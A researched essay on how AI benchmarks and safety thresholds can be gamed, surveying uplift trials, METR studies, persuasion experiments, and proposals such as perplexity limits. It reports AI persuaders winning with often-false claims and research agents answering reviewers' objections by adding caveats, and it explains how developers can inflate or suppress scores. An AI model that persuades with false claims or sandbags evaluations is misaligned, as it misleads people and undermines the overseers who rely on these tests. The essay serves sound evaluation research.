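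Several observations help explain why high benchmark scores didn't produce a clear benefit. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Four in ten participants who had models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick cells is easier to provide than a description. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Hong and colleagues also note that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice that an answer is wrong.

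The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer errors in the sequence analysis that many participants failed at, and people are getting better at using the models. The trial also didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so it can't show how many people could complete a whole project alone.

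### Code that passes the tests

The automated tests in SWE-bench Verified check only whether a fix works. In a real project, the maintainers who approve new code also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 fixes, most of which had passed the tests. The fixes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

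The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. They weren't told who or what had written each fix, and they approved 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. If a model passes the tests on 70% of tasks and the maintainers would approve its fix on 34%, its adjusted approval rate is 50%, and the gap between its test pass rate and its approval rate shrinks from 36 points to 20.

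After this adjustment, approval rates were still 24 points below test scores on average, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests. Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were only badly written. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more fixes approved than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected fixes failed only on code quality. Maintainers would probably value that progress, since they can tidy up a working fix faster than they can repair a broken one.

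METR found little sign of the overly strict tests that OpenAI had reported in its audits. It showed the maintainers fixes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those issues. OpenAI had concentrated on the hardest tasks, which may explain why it found more overly strict tests.

METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the original fixes, as OpenAI notes, often came out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. Better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. But a company that took a 60% score to mean that a model would resolve 60% of its bugs without supervision would have expected too much.

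### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools save programmers time even if the code needs tidying up. It randomly allowed or forbade the tools on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen from their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they had expected it to make them faster. The best models at the time could solve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

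METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published the results:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI now saves time, but both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

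Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25 of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial covers 60 hours of work and measures a saving of five hours, or about 8%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have deterred more of them. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

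Sceptics still often cite the 19% slowdown first, but it applies to tools from early 2025. The follow-up didn't produce a reliable newer figure.

### Research that the original authors rejected

Several release policies set thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research, and developers mostly test this ability with tasks that software can score, such as making training code run faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and had one or two of its authors grade the result. The agents couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

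They did this with two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data used to build a model for tables. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

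The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their judgement was much worse. Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, then dropped them after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. One tried several ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

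Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, in case their own harness had caused the earlier mistakes. Sol found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. A little bias can't explain such emphatic rejections, but the rejections don't show that the models fall below every policy's threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy referred to an entry-level researcher, and few entry-level researchers could write a good conference paper in six days.

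Developers sometimes offer an accepted paper as evidence that their system can do research. As Kirgis and colleagues note, a developer can submit many papers and publicise only one that is accepted, so such evidence has the same weakness as pass@k.

### Two ways to grade paid work

Other researchers have built benchmarks from paid work and had people judge the results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts choose between a model's work and a professional's, and a score of 50% counts as parity. In the project's updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons.

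Counting ties as successes makes parity easier to reach. A model that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 45% scores 55%, which is above the parity line even though the model loses more often than it wins. The best model, however, lost only about 26% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless nearly half were ties.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video and game development. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's.

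When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. The top score rose to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 achieved this score, about 39 projects, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Both benchmarks count work that is at least as good as a professional's, so the scoring rule can't explain most of the gap between 74% and 16%. The top scores may come from different models, but the difference in projects probably matters more. A freelance job may require a finished animation or a building plan, and one broken file can make the whole delivery useless. Neither benchmark measures how often a second professional would match the first. If other freelancers matched the reference work 70% of the time, about the rate at which maintainers approved human fixes, Fable 5's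 16.1% would be 23% of the human rate.

A much higher score on either benchmark wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these tests to accompany practical usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An employee also has to find out what the client wants, while the model is given this in the task description. Cost matters too. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5, though taking fewer turns doesn't make the finished work better.

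### Persuasion, where AI beat the experts

AI did much better in a direct contest with skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. On a 100-point scale, AI changed their views by more than every group of people did:

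| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than AI's. These experiments directly measured how much opinions changed, unlike the Reddit percentile behind o1's persuasion rating.

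The fourth experiment used real money. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people whose conversation was about something else, those who discussed the charity with canvassers gave 6.6 pence more and those who discussed it with AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

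AI's lead came largely from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and pace, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, the best people tested. But a political campaign has no reason to slow its AI down, so the unrestricted result is the one that matters for a safety trigger.

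Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who typed with strangers for a median of 14 minutes. Friends or face-to-face canvassers might do better against AI.

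### Why the results differ

The age of the models explains part of the pattern. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months on the same projects, so the biology trial and the first developer trial may both understate what current models can do. But age can't explain why AI did so much better at persuasion than at helping beginners in a laboratory. Both studies used Gemini 2.5 models and Claude Opus 4.1, although the beginners had Opus 4.1 only for the final days.

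A more important difference is that the persuasive AI worked alone, while the biology models relied on beginners to ask the questions and do the lab work. Practice with the tools didn't obviously help, since participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. They may have needed to know enough biology to spot a bad answer. To separate the model's ability from the user's, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and the two together. Pairing the agents with a researcher might have changed the outcome of the research trial, because the researcher could have acted on the AI reviewers' objections, which the agents answered only by hedging.

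The choice of tasks can push a result in either direction. Benchmark makers tend to choose clearly described tasks with answers they can score, which suits models. Kirgis and colleagues chose open-ended questions, and they acknowledge that agents might do better at more routine research. They also don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended work. If most progress comes from improving code against a fixed measure, benchmarks that leave out judgement may be closer to what a threshold for AI research should measure.

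Finally, people doing real work apply standards that the benchmark doesn't score. For example, maintainers reject ugly code that passes automated tests. A persuasion trial has less of this problem because it measures the outcome that a campaigner wants, but that outcome doesn't show whether the AI's claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a claim was false. A charity that replaced its canvassers because of the donation figures would also have to check whether the AI's claims to donors were true.

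## Thresholds designed to be harder to game

A trial on real work is hard to fake, but it can take weeks, as the biology trial did, so most thresholds will continue to depend on benchmark scores. Several designs could make those scores harder to game.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. They also thought that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They did not agree on how to set thresholds.

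### What gaming does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the next model will have some ability, and that a model with the ability would cross the threshold 90% of the time. If a model without it crosses only 5% of the time, a crossing raises the probability of the ability to:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 89%

If voting, tuning or leaked questions let models without the ability cross 30% of the time, a crossing raises it to only:

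(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 56%

Crossing the threshold multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by 18 when false positives are rare but by only 3 when they are common, though the news report would be the same in both cases.

Gaming also makes a crossing more likely. The forecaster should put the probability of a crossing at about 31% with the lower false-positive rate and 48% with the higher one, although the chance of the ability is 30% in both cases. A forecaster who is asked about the score therefore does better by guessing how much developers will game the test.

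### Private tests with few submissions

A benchmark's organiser can keep the questions secret so that they stay out of the training data. The organiser can also let each developer submit only a few times, which stops the developer from working out the answers from its scores.

A 500-question test has 501 possible scores, so each result gives the developer at most about nine bits of information, equivalent to nine yes-or-no answers. If every question is yes-or-no, the developer needs at least 56 results to recover the whole answer key. Three submissions reveal at most 27 bits. If the organiser rounds every score to the nearest five percentage points, each submission reveals less than five bits.

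The limit also reduces what a developer can gain by luck. In the earlier example of equally good systems, picking the best of 100 added about five points, while picking the best of three would add less than two.

A private test doesn't detect training on similar tasks, because that training also improves scores on unseen questions. The questions also aren't fully secret if the organiser has to send them to the developer's servers, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private games. Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the test. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench because it could read them. An organiser can make mistakes easier to find by letting independent reviewers see the questions and publishing them once the test is retired.

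A limit on submissions can weaken a safety trigger, because a developer could use its only submission on a badly configured model. An outside evaluator should be free to try several configurations and keep the highest score.

### A fixed budget and a neutral harness

The organiser can also set the number of attempts, the budget and the tools in advance, and run every model in the same harness. A developer then can't present the result of a vote among 25 answers as a single attempt, or use software that contains hints about the test.

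A limit on attempts is easy to get around, since a model can try several approaches within one long attempt. A limit on spending works better because it covers both long reasoning and repeated attempts. If the organiser allows $2 per question, a developer can combine 25 attempts by voting if the model costs 8 cents per attempt, but can make only two attempts if it costs $1.

A spending limit allows more attempts as prices fall. If the price of an attempt halves, $2 buys 50 votes instead of 25, and an unchanged model might now pass the human baseline. Customers benefit from the lower price, but a forecaster who wants to know whether models have become more capable should also compare scores at the same number of votes.

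A shared harness isn't necessarily fair, since Astra scored 62.7% in one ARC Prize harness and 99.9% in another. For a safety trigger, the evaluator should test the model in more than one harness and allow a budget as large as a serious attacker's.

### A margin below the human score

A developer can set its safety trigger below the human baseline, as METR's template recommends. The margin has to be wide enough to cover everything that could make a dangerous model look harmless.

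Suppose that experts average 60% on a multiple-choice biology test. The small expert panel and the limited number of questions each create 4 points of uncertainty. Better elicitation might raise the model's score by 13 points, and further training before the next test might add 5. The two sampling errors are independent, so they combine to about 6 points (√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7). Better elicitation and further training always push the score up, so the developer has to count both in full. The total margin is therefore 24 points, which puts the trigger at 36%.

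If each question has four options, random guessing scores 25%, so even a weak model might reach this trigger. The developer can narrow the margin by testing more thoroughly. If its tests already use voting and a good harness, it doesn't need to allow 13 points for them, and the trigger rises to 49%. Careful elicitation then helps the developer avoid some false alarms, whereas without a margin, careful elicitation only makes an unwelcome result more likely.

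*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a driver who is heading for a cliff and plans to stop near the edge, even though the brakes may work more slowly than expected. The analogy criticizes plans to halt a company when auditors aren't convinced that its model is safe, but it is equally a reason to set a threshold that triggers early.

Even with a margin, a developer can raise the baseline, and therefore the trigger, by choosing unusually skilled experts. For a milestone, the margin should be above the human baseline, so that a company can't claim to have beaten people when the model's lead is smaller than the measurement error.

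### Several benchmarks on one scale

Gaming one benchmark matters less if the threshold depends on many. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method from a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, called a "Rosetta Stone" for benchmarks. The method estimates how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is from all the available scores together. In its basic form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

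score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through benchmarks they share with other models.

Suppose a model would score 50% on each of ten equally hard benchmarks without benchmark-specific tuning, and its developer tunes it to score 70% on one of them. The model's average rises to 52%, so its estimated capability increases only slightly.

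The scale gives less protection if the developer raises all the scores at once, for example by training the model on multiple-choice questions. A developer can also leave out bad results. If the ten scores were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, publishing only the best five would make the model appear to average about 55%. Epoch could prevent this by running every test itself. A single scale is also a poor trigger for a particular danger, since mediocre scores on other tests could offset an exceptional score in virology.

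The scale has no natural human level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to add one by treating groups of people as if they were models and entering their published scores:

| Group | Estimated capability | Model for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
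| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Above every model in the data |

By this measure, leading models passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, and developers have released several generations of models since. The lab extended the trend in a straight line and forecast that models would match top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

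The lab got this ranking only by leaving out 8 of its 38 benchmarks. With all of them included, the average human scored higher than the experts. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense questions, which are easy for people but were long hard for AI, so the method rated ordinary people highly. Researchers had tested skilled generalists almost entirely on difficult science. When the lab filled the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, but the average human still ranked too high.

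Most of the groups have only two to four scores. The committee's level comes partly from a finance benchmark where the human figure, 79.6%, is how often experts agreed with each other. The top performer's level depends on a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a top player on GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a photograph was taken. The medallist scored 90% on mathematics problems of all levels, but the lab entered that score for the hardest level, so the estimate for top performers may be too high.

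These choices affect the forecast. Going from GPT-5's 2.81 in August 2025 to 4.53 in October 2027 requires a gain of about 0.8 points a year. At that rate, an error of half a point in the level for top performers would move the date by seven or eight months. The lab advises caution about its forecast and says that matching experts on these tests doesn't mean a model can replace them at work.

### Uplift trials as the trigger

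A policy can also base its trigger on an uplift trial, like the one with laboratory beginners. A model gains little from having memorised questions in such a trial, because participants have to complete a task that has no answer key.

A developer that must add safeguards only if a trial finds a statistically significant benefit can avoid them by running a small trial on a very hard task. A trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%. It needs about 430 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, which is also a doubling. With only 80 people in each group, a trial on the harder task would usually find no significant benefit, even if the model doubled people's chances of success.

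Vaccaro and colleagues favour requiring safeguards unless the whole confidence interval for uplift is below a worrying level chosen in advance. A small trial has a wide interval, so a model tested that way would rarely avoid the safeguards. A developer that wanted to avoid them would then have reason to pay for a larger trial.

The developer can still affect the result by choosing the participants, how they are trained and how much time they have. The comparison group also changes over time. As search engines add AI answers, people with "only the internet" get help from a model too, so the measured uplift shrinks even though the tested model is just as dangerous. A policy can avoid this by fixing the comparison tools, as OpenAI did when it defined its biology threshold relative to the tools of 2021.

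### A worked design: Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The forecasting website Metaculus has a long-running question on when developers will first announce a "weakly general" AI system. It combines several of these protections. One system has to meet four conditions:

- It can reliably pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people.
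- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as WinoGrande, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous word refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

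The limit on SAT papers guards against contamination, and the limit on playing time caps the amount of practice. The WinoGrande threshold is close to the human score of 94%, which crowdworkers reached by majority vote.

The system must also be unified. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or describe its progress and name objects while playing the game. Without this rule, a developer could pass all four tests by joining a chatbot, an exam solver and a game-playing program into a combination that can do little else. However, the chatbot could still read the game program's log and comment fluently on it, and Metaculus would have to decide whether the combination counts as one system or several.

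Requiring one system to pass all four tests makes false positives much rarer. Suppose each test is passed by 30% of systems without general ability and 90% of systems with it. If the results are independent, a system without general ability has a 0.8% chance of passing all four, and a system with it has a 66% chance. For the earlier forecaster with the 30% prior, a pass on all four would raise the probability of general ability to about 97%, compared with 56% for a pass on a single test.

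But there would still be a 13% chance that a system that fails at least one of the four has the ability, compared with 6% after failing a single test. The design therefore suits a milestone much better than a safety trigger, which should apply when a model passes any one of several tests. The gain will be smaller in practice because real results won't be independent. Training on common exam formats could help with more than one test.

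The strict conditions can also exclude a system that deserves to pass. Leading models train on much of the public web, which probably contains more than ten SAT papers, so a forecaster has to predict how Metaculus will interpret the limit on SAT papers in training data as well as what AI will be able to do.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't use answers at all. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, the model's log-perplexity is:

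−(1/N) · (log p₁ + … + log p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to this number, assuming the usual natural logarithms. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this on text kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. Pachocki published these approximate values:

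| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Later models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model given open mathematics problems | Groundbreaking results |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | None yet | Further abilities that he can't predict |

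He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor models. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In a companion statement, OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it "alongside other evaluations". The company also wants limits on how far AI exceeds people, but it gives no human score on the same text, so readers can't tell from perplexity alone where human level is.

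Ensembling wouldn't change the result, because the test uses the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed text, so there are no answers to vote on. Running the model 25 times gives the same probabilities each time. A harness with tools or retries wouldn't help either, since there are no answers for it to improve.

However, a developer could lower perplexity by averaging the probabilities of several models. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 at one point in the text and 0.3 at another, and a second model does the reverse. Each has a log-perplexity of 0.86. Averaging their probabilities gives the right token 0.45 both times, and the log-perplexity falls to 0.80. A shared standard would therefore have to require that the score come from a single model.

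If a safety limit stopped a developer's work when its model's perplexity fell too low, the developer would want perplexity to look high. It might choose a test text unlike the training data, or report the perplexity of an early version of the model. Contamination would instead lower perplexity, because a model predicts text better when it has already seen it. If customers came to treat perplexity as a measure of a model's IQ, companies would want it to look low.

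Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses:

1. Companies train on different data and use different test texts, so their numbers are hard to compare.
2. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Its value lies in the new abilities that tend to appear as it falls.
3. It misses advances made outside pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
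4. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. Near the floor, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in ability.

Deciding where to put a limit is hard because the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's code is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if that minimum is 0.6, but only 13% if it is 0.3.

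The third weakness, probably the most serious for a safety limit, is that perplexity misses some of the largest real gains because it doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. During that time, OpenAI added most of what its reasoning models can do through later training. A limit of 0.85, set when GPT-4 came out, would probably have let GPT-5.2 through. Leaving out later training is also why perplexity is hard to inflate with votes and harnesses.

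### Replies from researchers and rival companies

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, responded by reporting that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the text and both companies split text into tokens the same way.

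Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte, which divides the model's total prediction error by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. If one company's tokens average four bytes and another's three, log-perplexities of 0.8 and 0.6 both come to about 0.29 bits per byte, so the two models predict the text equally well even though the second looks much better on the original measure. The problem may also affect OpenAI's graph, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that the published values may not correct for this.

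Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model can predict a common mistake very well if the text contains it.

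Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Pachocki concedes that this was not clear in advance. A limit at 0.70 therefore can't serve as a threshold for a particular danger, though it can slow development in general. thezvi also questions how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower perplexity, since many other things were improving at the same time.

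Some of the proposal's supporters work at METR. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure, but preferred it to limits on compute alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

The proposal lacks much of what a binding limit would need. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would check. Pachocki also didn't set the first limit or a date.

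Anthropic had already said that it prefers tests of what models can do, thezvi reports. Because the company had recently sold shares to the public, thezvi thought securities law might keep it from publishing comparable figures before mid-December. Its chief executive outlined a different plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified government agency would set the thresholds, but he proposed no values.

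If an agency set the thresholds, a developer couldn't move them just before its next model arrives, but the developer's evidence might still be dishonest. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could write rules for company risk reports that a determined developer would find hard to game. Westover similarly objects to letting models proceed once their developers have argued convincingly that they are safe, because nobody yet knows how to make that argument properly for a dangerous model. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to approve.

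Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers to cap the computing that companies use for AI research. Such a cap doesn't depend on test scores, so a developer can't get around it by tuning a model or holding back its performance. But some of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed considered limits on training compute easy to game, while others considered them easy to measure. A research cap has a similar weakness, because a company that learns to run each experiment with half the computing can run twice as many.
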